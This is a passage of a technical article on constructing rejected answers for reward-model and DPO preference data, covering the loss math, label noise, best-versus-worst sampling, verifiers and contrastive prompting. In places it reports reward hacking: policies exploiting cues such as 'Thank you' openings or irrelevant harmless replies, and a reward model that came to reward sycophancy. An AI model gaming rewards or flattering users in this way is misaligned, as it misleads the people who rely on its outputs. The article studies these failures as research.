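# Constructing rejected answers for training reward models

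## What a reward model learns from a preferred and a rejected answer

A reward model gives a numerical score to an answer to a prompt. Developers use the scores to train another model, called the policy, or to select among its outputs. The policy may be a language model or the controller of a robot. Reward models are useful where people can recognise a good output but cannot write down a rule for one. For example, most readers could pick the better of two letters of condolence, but nobody has a short program that checks whether such a letter has the right tone.

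*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then use reinforcement learning to shift the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is also useful without reinforcement learning, because a system can have the language model write several answers to one prompt and return the one with the highest score.

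A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one marked preferred and the other marked rejected. The model learns only from the differences between the two answers. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the source of the rejected answer therefore determines which distinctions the model can learn.

### How people usually collect pairs

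*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) describes an influential early version of the method, which dealt with movement rather than text. Contractors watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. They could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them. A choice typically took three to five seconds, and a whole experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of absolute scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains.

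*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes much the same routine for language models. Developers take a model they have already fine-tuned on good examples, sample two answers to each prompt, and ask human labelers which they prefer. The rejected answer is whichever one the labelers liked less, so nobody designs it.

For example, a model might be asked how long a trip takes if the train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 16:45. One sampled answer gives 2 hours from 14:10 to 16:10 and 35 minutes from 16:10 to 16:45, for a total of 2 hours 35 minutes. Another might have the same first step but give 45 minutes for the second stretch, for a total of 2 hours 45 minutes. A labeler who checks the subtraction will prefer the correct answer, and the two answers with that label form a preference pair.

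A preference label records which of two answers a labeler judged better. Lambert notes that the preferred answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative; both answers may be wrong, or both right. Labelers often rate how much better one answer is on a five-point or eight-point scale, but before training, developers commonly discard the rating and keep only which answer was preferred. A rejected answer that is wrong by ten minutes then gets the same label as one that is wrong by ten hours.

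### The Bradley–Terry formula and the loss

To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which others have used to rank sports teams. It makes the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their scores r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

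The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score is the margin, and the training loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(margin)

with the natural logarithm. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the average loss over all pairs small, which means making the margins large and positive.

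Suppose the reward model scores the correct train answer 1.2 and the faulty one 0.2. The margin is 1, the probability of preferring the correct answer is 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If a labeler had mistakenly marked the faulty answer as preferred, the scores would be the same, but the margin would be −1, the probability of the recorded label would be 0.27, and the loss would be 1.31.

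How strongly a pair moves the parameters depends on the margin too. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin has size 1 − σ(margin), which serves as the weight of the pair in the update:

| Margin | Probability of the recorded label | Loss | Weight in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

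*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this weighting as a built-in search for hard examples, because pairs with similar scores get much more weight than pairs the model already separates with confidence. If a rejected answer is constructed to be absurdly bad, its pair soon reaches a margin of 4 or more, and the model then learns almost nothing from it. The heaviest weights fall on pairs that the model ranks against their label, and these often include pairs with a wrong label. In the train example, the reversed label gets almost three times the weight of the correct one.

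Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that yields the formula. Every answer has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between an annotator's biases towards two answers follows a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, the probability of 0.73 is the share of annotators who would choose the correct answer. Sun and colleagues also argue that most uses of a reward model do not need this probability. Picking the best of several answers only requires scores that rank them correctly, which an ordinary classifier trained to tell preferred answers from rejected ones can also provide.

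### What never differs within a pair

Adding 100 to both scores in the train example leaves the margin at 1 and the loss at 0.31, so both sets of scores fit the data equally well. Zhao proves in one line that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged, because it cancels in the subtraction. A score therefore has no meaningful zero, and a 3 for an answer about trains and a 1 for an answer about tax law do not show that the train answer is better.

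The same cancellation applies to the content of the answers. Imagine a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features: one for correct arithmetic, one for visible working, one for politeness, and so on. The margin is then

margin = w₁(f₁(A) − f₁(B)) + w₂(f₂(A) − f₂(B)) + …

where f₁(A) is the value of the first feature in answer A and w₁ is its weight. If both answers show their working, that term is zero whatever its weight, and the pair exerts no pull on the weight. If both answers show their working in every pair of the dataset, training never touches the weight at all. Whatever never differs within a pair is never taught.

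Real reward models are neural networks and have no such tidy list of features. Training on one difference can change how the network scores another, so a feature that the pairs don't teach does not necessarily keep its starting value. But the change is a side effect, and no pair in the data corrects it if it goes the wrong way. Sun and colleagues observe that a typical dataset compares each answer with just one other answer, so the score of any new answer depends entirely on what the network generalises from features of old ones. Errors in these scores can matter a good deal later, because reinforcement learning moves the policy towards high scores, even in regions that no pair covered.

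The two train answers above differ only in one subtraction and its consequence, so a reward model can learn something about subtraction from them but nothing about whether to show working. If the rejected answer were instead a curt "about three hours", the pair would differ in accuracy, length, working and tone, and the label would not show which of these made the answer worse. Zhao gives a similar medical example, in which the preferred answer is cautious about its uncertainty and the rejected one is shorter but leaves out a critical caveat. One comparison is not enough to determine how much the rater valued caution and how much concision, but many comparisons are, provided that the two vary separately across the dataset.

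### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It keeps a frozen copy of the initial policy as a reference model and scores an answer as β log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer)), where π and π_ref are the probabilities of the answer under the policy being trained and the reference model, and β is a constant that controls how far the policy may drift from the reference. An answer scores high if training has made it more probable than it was. DPO puts this score into the same Bradley–Terry loss, so each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The score comes from solving the standard reinforcement-learning objective for the reward. The solution also includes a term that depends only on the prompt and would take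 a great deal of computation, but this term cancels because the loss contains only differences between rewards.

Much of the evidence on rejected answers comes from DPO. It may not apply to separate reward models, which use the same loss and can use the same data but generalise differently. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found that the score implied by a DPO-trained policy fits the training pairs about as well as a separate reward model does, but ranks new pairs less accurately, especially when they come from a different distribution. To find the cause, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds of model from the same six language models (1 to 8 billion parameters) on the same general-purpose preference data. The DPO-style models were less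 robust to paraphrased or translated test answers, but did about as well or better on mathematics and code, which were new subjects for both.

Razin and colleagues' explanation, with proofs for simplified settings, is that the DPO score depends heavily on the particular words in an answer, while a separate reward model works from the network's internal representation of the whole text. The two methods should therefore differ most when a rejected answer is only a few words away from the preferred one, so such pairs need special care. A simpler problem is that researchers often judge DPO by the quality of the text the trained policy writes, as Rafailov and colleagues did, and a policy can write better text without getting better at judging other models' answers.

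### Labels from a judge and labels by construction

The discussion so far assumes that a judge reads both answers and chooses one. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the judge is usually a human annotator or a carefully prompted language model. The answers don't have to come from the policy either. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) lists public datasets in which people ranked answers that other people wrote, and newer ones in which models produced both the answers and the rankings.

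A label by construction is a preference label that follows from how the two answers were made, so nobody has to compare them. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The developer prompts a model twice, once with the condition about the letter and once without it. The poem written under the condition becomes the preferred answer, the other becomes the rejected one, and the developer stores both with the full prompt. The method is cheap, scales to any number of prompts, and lets the developer target one particular fault.

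Lambert remarks that the poem written without the condition was also a worse poem. The developer meant to teach the reward model about the letter g, but the two poems also differ in quality.

A constructed rejected answer relies on four premises, and each of them can fail for the train question:

1. The rejected answer is worse. A program that rewrites the final figure might turn "2 hours 35 minutes" into "155 minutes", which is the same length of time. The label then marks a correct answer as rejected.
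2. It is worse in the intended respect. If the aim is to teach arithmetic, a bare "2 hours 35 minutes" without working is a poor choice of rejected answer. Many readers would like it less, but the arithmetic is right.
3. Nothing else systematically gives it away. If every rejected answer in the dataset is shorter than its partner, or lacks a final full stop, the reward model can reach a low loss by learning that sign and never look at a subtraction.
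4. It resembles the mistakes the reward model will meet in use. A trip of nine days is certainly wrong, but a competent policy will hardly ever propose it. "2.35 hours", from subtracting the times as if they were decimals, is a more likely slip.

Sampling answers from the policy and asking a judge to compare them largely ensures that the rejected answer resembles a real mistake, because the policy actually produced it. Lambert reports a common assumption that pairs should come from the current family of models, since different models have different writing habits. However, this method relies on the judge being right, and the developer cannot choose the fault. Constructing the rejected answer lets the developer choose the fault, but the developer must then make sure of everything else.

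### Random flips

Judges err and constructions misfire, so some labels mark the better answer as rejected. The simplest description of this label noise is a random flip. Let p be the true probability that A is preferred to B, and suppose that each label is reversed with probability ε, the flip rate, whatever the pair contains. A recorded preference for A arises in two ways: the true preference was for A and the label survived, or it was for B and the label flipped. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, write the sum as

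observed probability = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

If the true preference probability is p = 0.73 and labels are flipped with probability ε = 0.1, the observed probability is 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.1, or about 0.68. Flips move every preference probability towards one half, so a model that fits the recorded labels learns a smaller margin than the true one. At ε = 0.5, the observed probability is one half for every pair, so the labels contain no information about which answer is preferred.

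The 2017 experiments with robots and Atari games already used a version of this correction. The researchers assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people make some errors however large the true difference is. Half of random answers are right by luck, so this assumption corresponds to ε = 0.05.

The formula separates real disagreement among annotators, which a p of 0.73 can reflect, from mistakes, which ε represents. It is impossible to tell from a single recorded label which of the two produced it. The formula also treats every pair as equally prone to error. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) rejects this assumption and uses a flip probability that depends on the content of the pair and the relation between its answers. The objection is especially strong for constructed labels, because their errors can be concentrated in one kind of prompt. A program that turns "2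 hours 35 minutes" into "155 minutes" will make the equivalent change to every duration it converts and leave the other prompts alone.

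## Rejected answers found by sampling and judging

A developer can obtain a rejected answer by sampling several answers to a prompt and letting a judge decide which one to reject, rather than by deliberately making an answer worse. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) call this the most common way to build preference pairs in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*. Rafailov and colleagues described the method for language models with two answers and a human judge. The judge can also be an existing reward model, a prompted language model or a program that checks the answer. With these automated judges, it is practical to evaluate dozens of answers per prompt, so the developer can also choose which two to pair.

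### West-of-N

Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, used a model trained on existing preferences as the judge. The name joins "best of N" and "worst of N". The method starts from a set of labelled pairs and a set of prompts without labels:

1. Train a base preference model on the labelled pairs. It reads two answers together and gives the probability that the first is better.
2. For each unlabelled prompt, sample N answers from the policy. The main experiments used N = 64.
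3. Run a knockout tournament. The base model compares 32 random pairs, then winners meet winners and losers meet losers until one overall winner and one overall loser remain.
4. Mark the overall winner as preferred and the overall loser as rejected.
5. Train a new reward model on an equal mix of the original pairs and the new ones.

The tournament takes 94 comparisons per prompt, while comparing every answer with every other would take 2,016. An ordinary reward model can also serve as the judge. It scores all N answers, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form the pair.

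The argument for taking the extremes is that they are easier to label. With N = 2, the base model has to label whatever pair it gets, even if it scores the two answers almost equally, while with N = 64 it labels only the pair it can label most confidently. Pace and colleagues support this with a theorem. Suppose the base model's probability that one answer beats another is within δ of the true probability for every prompt and every pair. Then, as N grows without limit, the best-of-N answer truly beats the worst-of-N answer with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

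The proof starts with a pair whose true order is certain. The base model gives that order a probability of at least 1 − δ. The selected pair has the highest probability of all, so the base model gives it at least 1 − δ too. Its true probability can be lower by at most another δ, which makes it at least 1 − 2δ. If δ is 0.1, at least 80% of the labels are right.

The theorem's conditions are hard to meet. The limit δ must hold for every pair, which good average accuracy does not ensure. The base models in the experiments agreed with 67% to 73% of human test labels, but those averages don't show how wrong the models were about their worst pair. Searching many samples for the highest probability is also likely to find answers that the base model badly misjudges. The theorem does not cover N = 64 or any other finite number. It also requires some pair whose order is certain. Unlimited sampling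 will usually produce one, because the policy eventually writes gibberish, but a reward model learns little from rejecting gibberish.

So the case for West-of-N rests mostly on experiments. Pace and colleagues trained models of 2 and 11 billion parameters, small by current standards, on public preference data. For summaries of Reddit posts, they gave the base model half of the human labels and compared several ways of adding pairs:

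| Training data | Accuracy on human test pairs | Win rate of the answer it picks from 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human labels | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus pairs of two samples | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus best of N against a random sample | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus best of N against worst of N | 72.5% | 90.4% |

A separate model, trained on held-out human labels, judged the win rate against a single sample from the policy. Labelling two random samples made results slightly worse, as expected from the argument, and only pairing the best sample with the worst improved both measures. Accuracy rose by up to about 2.3 percentage points across datasets, while doubling the human data typically adds about one. Gains were smaller where the base model was less accurate.

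The policy was also orders of magnitude more likely to write the West-of-N answers than the answers in the human dataset, some of which came from other models. When Pace and colleagues repeated the procedure with samples from the policy after reinforcement learning, the reward model gained less on the old human test pairs but became better at picking good answers from the new policy. Accuracy on a fixed test set can therefore understate the value of rejected answers that the policy is likely to write.

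A larger N has a drawback even if the judge never errs, the case Pukdee and colleagues analyse. It widens the margins, which helps when there are few pairs, but more of the pairs set the very best answers against the very worst, leaving few comparisons between middling answers to train the reward model on. In their experiment with answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 2,048 pairs chosen from 16 samples each worked as well as 8,192 pairs of two samples, although the larger set needed only half as much generated text. They recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when labels are cheap. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that with DPO, the lowest-scoring of many samples was not the best one to reject. This result concerns how close the two answers should be.

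### How accurate the judges are

According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), the company first had a language model compare two answers, asked it again with the order swapped, and kept the pair only if the two verdicts agreed. It later switched to its own reward model, which scores each answer separately, because that model was more accurate on the hard chat questions of RewardBench, a public collection of answer pairs with known labels. On these questions, where the two answers are difficult to tell apart, the reward model was 87% accurate and the language-model judge 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

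These figures show that a good reward model beat one language-model judge, not that reward models are better judges in general. NVIDIA's results for the same category put Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, at 81% and GPT-4o at 70%. The differences among language models were nearly as large as the reward model's lead over that judge. The reward model had also been trained on 10,000 examples that people annotated for this purpose.

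In *VA-Judger*, Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026) replaced their language-model judge with people to build a reward model for generated video clips with sound. For easy pairs, they paired clips from a weak generator with clips from a stronger one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgments matched those of human annotators on 80% of 200 pairs. For hard pairs, they ran one generator twice on the same prompt with different random seeds, and Gemini's judgments matched people's on only 60% of 200 pairs. With a sample of that size, the true rate for hard pairs could plausibly be from 53% to 67%.

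Huang and colleagues then had people label all 9,146 hard pairs. They still used Gemini to write explanations for training, but kept only the 4,436 whose verdict and supporting scores matched the human annotation. The reward model's verdicts matched the human labels on 66% of hard test pairs from generators whose answers it had trained on, compared with about 55% for the model they started from.

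Their hard pairs are the kind that plain sampling produces, with one model making two attempts at the same prompt. A judge that does well on a mixture of strong and weak models may do much worse on these. Some of the disagreement probably reflects taste, since people also differ over close pairs, but a label that matches another person's choice only 60% of the time is weak evidence about which clip is worse.

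### Rules and verifiers

If a question has a known answer, a program can judge the solutions. For the train question, it would extract the final answer from each sampled solution, compare it with "2 hours 35 minutes" and reject a solution that ends in "2 hours 45 minutes". NVIDIA used such checks for mathematics and for instructions that a program can test, such as a required number of paragraphs, and used the model judges for the other prompts.

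Sampling does not always produce both a correct and an incorrect solution to a problem, so Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026), in *Forward versus Backward*, sampled up to five solutions to each of 2,000 school mathematics problems. They used real errors because they expected invented ones to miss the ways models fail. DPO on the resulting pairs raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 350 test problems from 83.1% to 86.6%, or about twelve more correct answers. None of the three conditions they compared used only invented errors, so the gain does not show that real errors are better for training.

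Verifiers can accept wrong answers or, if they are too strict, reject correct ones. *TinyV* (2025) lists cases in which a rule-based checker for mathematics marked an answer wrong because of spacing, as with "f(x)=2x" for "f(x) = 2 x", or notation, as with ∞ for +∞. A training pair built from such an error has a rejected answer that is no worse than the chosen one. These errors also follow patterns, so if the reference answers always use one notation, a reward model can learn to prefer it.

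A verifier that checks only the final answer also accepts bad reasoning. Suppose a model treats the two train times as decimals, subtracts 14.10 from 16.45 to get 2.35, and reports 2 hours 35 minutes. This is correct, but the method works only when the minutes need no borrowing. For a train that leaves at 14:50 and arrives at 16:10, it gives 1.60, or "1 hour 60 minutes", when the trip takes 1 hour 20 minutes. If the other sample converts the times properly but then makes a small mistake, the verifier picks the unsound method over the sound one.

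Many real solutions reach a correct final answer through flawed reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts these solutions into types. One finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks only for the absolute value. Another goes through confused steps and then states the correct x = 1003 without justification. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) adds solutions that assume convenient values of a function without explaining why. In an example from *PRIME* (2026), a rule-based checker rejected a correct result because it was written as "4pi" instead of "4π", while an outcome checker accepted the same answer despite its flawed derivation.

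The rejected solution has a similar problem, since a wrong final answer may follow from nine good steps and one bad one. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, found that DPO on ordinary pairs of right and wrong solutions stopped improving as they added problems. They got steady gains by finding the first step from which the model was unlikely to recover, and rejecting the solution only up to that step. To find it, they sampled many continuations from each point in the solution and used a program to check only the final answers. Training on these pairs together with the correct solutions improved accuracy as much as training on eight times as many correct solutions alone.

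A rule can also give partial credit. Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model to Critique Them All*, built a reward model called ToolRM for tool calls, the structured requests that a language model sends to other software. They collected tasks with a known correct call from seven public datasets and had five language models attempt each one. A program then scored every attempt from 0 to 1:

1. An attempt with the wrong number of calls, or with exact duplicates, scores 0.
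2. For each correct call, the program finds the attempted call with the same name and the most similar arguments.
3. The similarity is the number of arguments that match exactly, divided by the number of different arguments that appear in either call.
4. The attempt's score is the average over the correct calls.

If the correct call looks up trains from Leeds to York on "3 May", an attempt with the right stations and "4 May" scores 2/3. An attempt with "May 3" also scores 2/3, although it means the same day, because the rule compares text. The higher-scoring attempt in a pair becomes the preferred one, even if it contains an error. Li and colleagues dropped tasks that all five models solved, because there was nothing to compare, and tasks that none solved, because they suspected the prompt or reference answer was faulty.

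ToolRM reports that a model trained to predict the scores directly learned to imitate the spread of scores in the training data instead of analysing the calls. Comparing pairs worked better, so the final model reads two attempts, writes an evaluation and names the better one. It does not score single answers. After training on about 30,000 pairs, the best version rose from 58% to 72% on a test with unfamiliar tasks, where Claude 4 Sonnet reached 64% and the best existing reward model 71%. The test favours reward models that score answers separately, because they would get 50% by guessing, while a judge that compares two answers had to be right in both orders to score a point and would get only 25%.

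Law has few answers that a program can match. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, therefore combined a language-model judge with a fixed rule. They took 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and gave four language models ten passages with each question. In half of the cases the supporting passage was among the ten, and in the other half it was missing, so the right response was to decline. The judge labelled each response on separate criteria, and the rule turned the labels into preferences:

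- If the passages contain the answer, the rule compares whether the responses attempt an answer, then whether the passages support it, then whether it is correct, then whether it is complete. The first difference decides.
- If the passages do not contain the answer, a response that declines beats one that answers.

The rule dropped ties, which left 1,220 pairs from 3,600 comparisons. A major advantage of the rule is that each pair comes with the reason for its label, so a developer can check that the rejected answer is worse in the intended way. But because of the order of the criteria, a response that sticks to the passages and reaches the wrong legal conclusion beats a correct one that relies partly on knowledge from the model's training.

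Franzone and colleagues also had other language models repeat the labelling. The new preferences agreed with the original ones in 91.7% of pairs and reversed them in only 1.2%. This suggests the labels are consistent, but the models could all share the same misunderstanding of the law, and Franzone and colleagues acknowledge that legal experts still need to check the labels.

The pairs had another fault, which agreement among judges could not reveal. A refusal is usually much shorter than an invented answer, so length often indicated which response was preferred. DPO on the original pairs raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on legal test pairs only from 59% to 62%. After the researchers rewrote responses to make the lengths similar, accuracy reached 82%. The difference in length came from the models' natural behaviour, so sampling does not guarantee that the intended flaw is the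 only thing distinguishing the rejected answer.

### Errors and biases that carry over from the judge

A judge's random errors shrink the margins that the reward model learns, as the formula for random flips describes, but if the judge has a consistent bias, the reward model learns that bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured several such biases in reward models and language-model judges. These models preferred structured answers, such as lists, in 89.5% of comparisons, and their choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases across all the biases tested. If a developer uses one of these models as the judge, too many of the rejected answers will be plain prose.

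Pairing the highest- and lowest-scored of many samples can make this worse. Suppose that a judge's score is an answer's true quality plus a bonus proportional to its length, that quality and length are independent and normally distributed, and that length accounts for a fifth of the variance in scores. With two samples, the judge labels 85% of pairs correctly, and the preferred answer is longer in 65% of them. With the best and worst of 64, almost every label is correct, but the preferred answer is longer in about 95% of pairs. West-of-N's argument about correct labels would hold here, but a reward model could fit nearly all of the labels by measuring length instead of quality.

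Pace and colleagues considered the related risk that a large N would select answers that fool the base model, but saw no sign of it up to N = 64. They also evaluated the new reward models with separate judges. With the original judge's labels, any bias the reward models shared with that judge would have counted as accuracy.

Instructing the judge to avoid a bias may not prevent it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used Gemma, an open language model from Google, to choose between answers, guided by the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. That constitution discourages sycophancy. The researchers then fitted a reward model to Gemma's choices. Its score is a weighted sum of named behaviours, much like that of the simplified reward model in the previous section. The weight on sycophancy came out positive, so the reward model rewarded sycophancy despite the judge's instructions.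 Because sycophancy had its own weight, the researchers could see the problem and forbid positive weights on undesirable behaviours.

Some of a judge's biases come from the language model it was built on, rather than from its instructions or preference labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that public reward models differ systematically in the values they favour, depending on which language model their developers started from. Two judges built on the same language model may therefore agree because they share a bias, so a second judge is more useful if it comes from a different model family.

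## Rejected answers written on request or for a different question

A judge that compares sampled answers can pass its biases on to the reward model. A developer can avoid the comparison by having a capable language model write an answer that should be worse. The developer can ask for a bad answer outright, or alter the question and use a good answer to the altered version as the rejected answer to the original. Both methods label an answer by how it was produced, so the labels are accurate only if the model carries out its instructions well.

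### Two prompts that differ in a word or two

Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, ran a language model on two versions of each prompt. Each version has a short description of the wanted reply just before the model's turn, such as "ethical response" in one and "unethical response" in the other. The answer to the "ethical" version becomes the preferred one, and the answer to the "unethical" version becomes the rejected one. To sharpen the contrast, they attached the opposite description to the model's earlier replies in the conversation.

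Yang and colleagues give two rules for writing the pair of prompts. The positive prompt must be more likely to produce the desired quality, and the wording of the two prompts should otherwise be as similar as possible. The first rule is meant to make the rejected answer worse in the intended respect, and the second to keep other differences from revealing which answer was rejected. They advise paying more attention to the second, because the method amplifies even small hints. When their prompts mentioned politeness, starting most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry" became an easy way to earn reward, so they removed many of these mentions. When the prompts asked only for harmlessness, the trained policy often wrote replies unrelated to the conversation, since a meaningless reply is rarely harmful.

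The argument for contrasting prompts is that two samples from the same prompt are often about equally good, so a weak judge's choice between them is mostly noise. In one of the paper's examples, both replies help the user damage someone's reputation, yet the judge gave one of them a 58% chance of being better. Contrasting prompts usually produce a clearer difference but fewer close pairs.

To test this, Yang and colleagues generated pairs with LLaMA models of 7 and 30 billion parameters that had no training in following instructions. They then trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on the pairs and measured how often these agreed with human labels on 2,000 pairs:

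| Model that wrote the pairs | Source of the label | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | AI judge | 35.6% | 60.6% |
| 7B | Contrasting prompts | 52.4% | 64.4% |
| 30B | AI judge | 45.7% | 66.2% |
| 30B | Contrasting prompts | 55.9% | 66.7% |

Contrasting prompts have a large lead on harmlessness mainly because the AI judge did so badly. Their 7B result, 52.4%, is barely better than guessing. Reversing every prediction of the model that scored 35.6% would give 64.4%, the best harmlessness figure. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small model asked which reply is "less harmful" may react to the word "harmful". The judge's instructions also partly rewarded helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness. With a few worked examples in its prompt, the 30B judge produced a reward model with 57.0% agreement, slightly above contrasting prompts without such examples.

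A cleaner test keeps the pairs and changes only the labels. Yang and colleagues had the AI judge relabel the pairs from contrasting prompts, trained a policy with each set of labels, and asked GPT-4 to compare the policies' outputs. The table gives the share of comparisons that the policy with construction labels won:

| Model that wrote and relabelled the pairs | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
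|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 86.0% | 86.3% | 88.8% |
| 30B | 54.6% | 47.3% | 36.4% |

The 7B model was much better at writing a contrast than at recognising one, but this advantage had mostly disappeared at 30B. Both models are very weak by current standards, so the result is a poor reason to prefer construction labels to a good judge. The loss on story outlines is also uncertain, because GPT-4 was the only judge and it can disagree with human annotators. When Yang and colleagues compared their full method with AI-judged sampling at 30B, GPT-4 preferred the outlines from AI-judged training 64% of the time, while human annotators slightly preferred those from contrasting prompts.

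### Writing the second answer from the first

With contrasting prompts, the model writes the two answers separately, so they can differ in many unintended ways. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *RMBoost*, instead show the model the first answer before it writes the second:

1. Sample one answer in the ordinary way.
2. Decide whether the second answer should be better or worse.
3. Give the model the prompt, the first answer, this decision and a list of quality aspects, such as coverage and accuracy for a summary. Ask it to improve or damage the first answer in one or more of these aspects.
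4. Optionally, have an AI judge check the pair and discard it if the quality is low.

For the train question, the first answer might correctly calculate 2 hours 35 minutes. A model told to make that answer less accurate could change the second stretch from 35 to 45 minutes and leave the rest unchanged.

Shen, Xu and colleagues trained four small reward models on each of three datasets, with Google's PaLM 2-L writing the pairs. When trained only on constructed pairs, the reward models were more accurate with RMBoost than with RLCD in seven of the twelve cases, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one. When the researchers added human-labelled pairs, RMBoost led in eleven cases and tied in one, but nine of those leads were under two percentage points. One of the larger gains was on questions about Wikipedia passages, where one reward model was 63.7% accurate with human data alone.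 Its accuracy fell to 61.3% when they added AI-judged pairs, but rose to 64.1% when they added RLCD pairs instead, and to 68.0% with RMBoost pairs.

When the model was told only to write a good or bad response, without a list of aspects, accuracy on the same questions fell from 68.0% to 63.7%, so the constructed pairs no longer added anything to the human data. Leaving out the final check by an AI judge lowered accuracy by only about half a point. RMBoost uses roughly 30% more tokens than RLCD, mainly because the model has to read the first answer. A developer who already has good answers can use them as the preferred ones and skip one generation, which also improved accuracy on two of the three datasets.

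Shen, Xu and colleagues also offer a mathematical account of what construction does to training. Learning from constructed pairs is equivalent to learning from human-labelled pairs with each pair's loss multiplied by a weight:

β = probability of the pair and its label in the constructed data / their probability in the human-labelled data

If β is 1 for every pair, construction causes no distortion. For sampled pairs with an AI judge, only the label can differ. Let p be the true probability of the recorded label and ε the judge's flip rate. The formula for random flips then gives

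β = ((1 − 2ε)p + ε) / p

If people would choose the recorded label only 1% of the time and ε is 0.1, β is 0.108 / 0.01 = 10.8, so the wrong label has almost eleven times the influence it should have.

In RMBoost, the first answer y₁ is an ordinary sample, so the distortion comes from the second answer y₂ and the label:

β = [Pr(y₂ | prompt, y₁, label, instruction) / Pr(y₂ | prompt)] × [½ / p]

The first factor expresses the fourth premise. If the policy would hardly ever write y₂ without the special instruction, the denominator is very small and the weight is very large. RLCD has a similar factor for each of its two answers because special prompts shape both. RMBoost's measured weights were closer to 1.

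Shen, Xu and colleagues drop the second factor because swapping the order of the answers makes both labels equally common across the dataset. But p still depends on the two answers in a given pair. If the model tried to make an answer worse and failed, p may be close to zero, and β grows just as it does when the judge is mistaken. The simplified formula therefore relies on the rejected answer actually being worse.

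### Asking for a particular mistake

Some prompts specify the bad answer in more detail. *Cooper* (2025) gives the model a mathematics problem with a correct solution and asks for a plausible but wrong solution of similar length, so that length doesn't reveal which solution is wrong. But the prompt also requires wrong reasoning throughout, whereas a competent policy is more likely to make one mistake among several correct steps.

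*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) asks a model to rewrite an answer so that it shows one assigned type of failure but still looks natural. The same model then grades the rewritten answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each item of a checklist, and the answer does not have to fail every item. The grades show how the answer became worse, but a model that misunderstands an item may make the same mistake in writing and in grading.

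Models often fail to write subtly wrong answers when asked. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built LLMBar, a test for AI judges. For one part, they asked GPT-4 for answers that looked good but were unhelpful or incorrect. Most were either correct or obviously wrong, and they kept only 47 pairs for the test. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, asked newer models for subtly wrong answers to use in training a reward model. They report that this was unsuccessful but give no figures.

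Another problem is that a modern chat model may well refuse to write an unethical reply. Because the label is assigned by construction, the refusal then becomes the rejected answer. If this happens often, data meant to teach harmlessness will teach the reward model to penalise refusals. RLCD was less affected because its LLaMA models had no safety training.

Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, had more success with direct requests. They asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to write answers with one of five faults: a wrong fact, an incomplete answer, irrelevant material, a missing part or a departure from the instruction. For a wrong fact, the prompt tells the model to explain how its answer will be wrong before writing it. The example in that prompt fluently describes the kookaburra, an Australian bird, as native to Korea. GPT-4 then checked that each answer was incorrect. Leaving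 these pairs out of the training data lowered the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter judge by about 3 to 5 percentage points on all three test collections. Direct requests can produce useful rejected answers, at least when the prompt names the fault and a later check removes answers that turn out to be correct.

### A good answer to a different question

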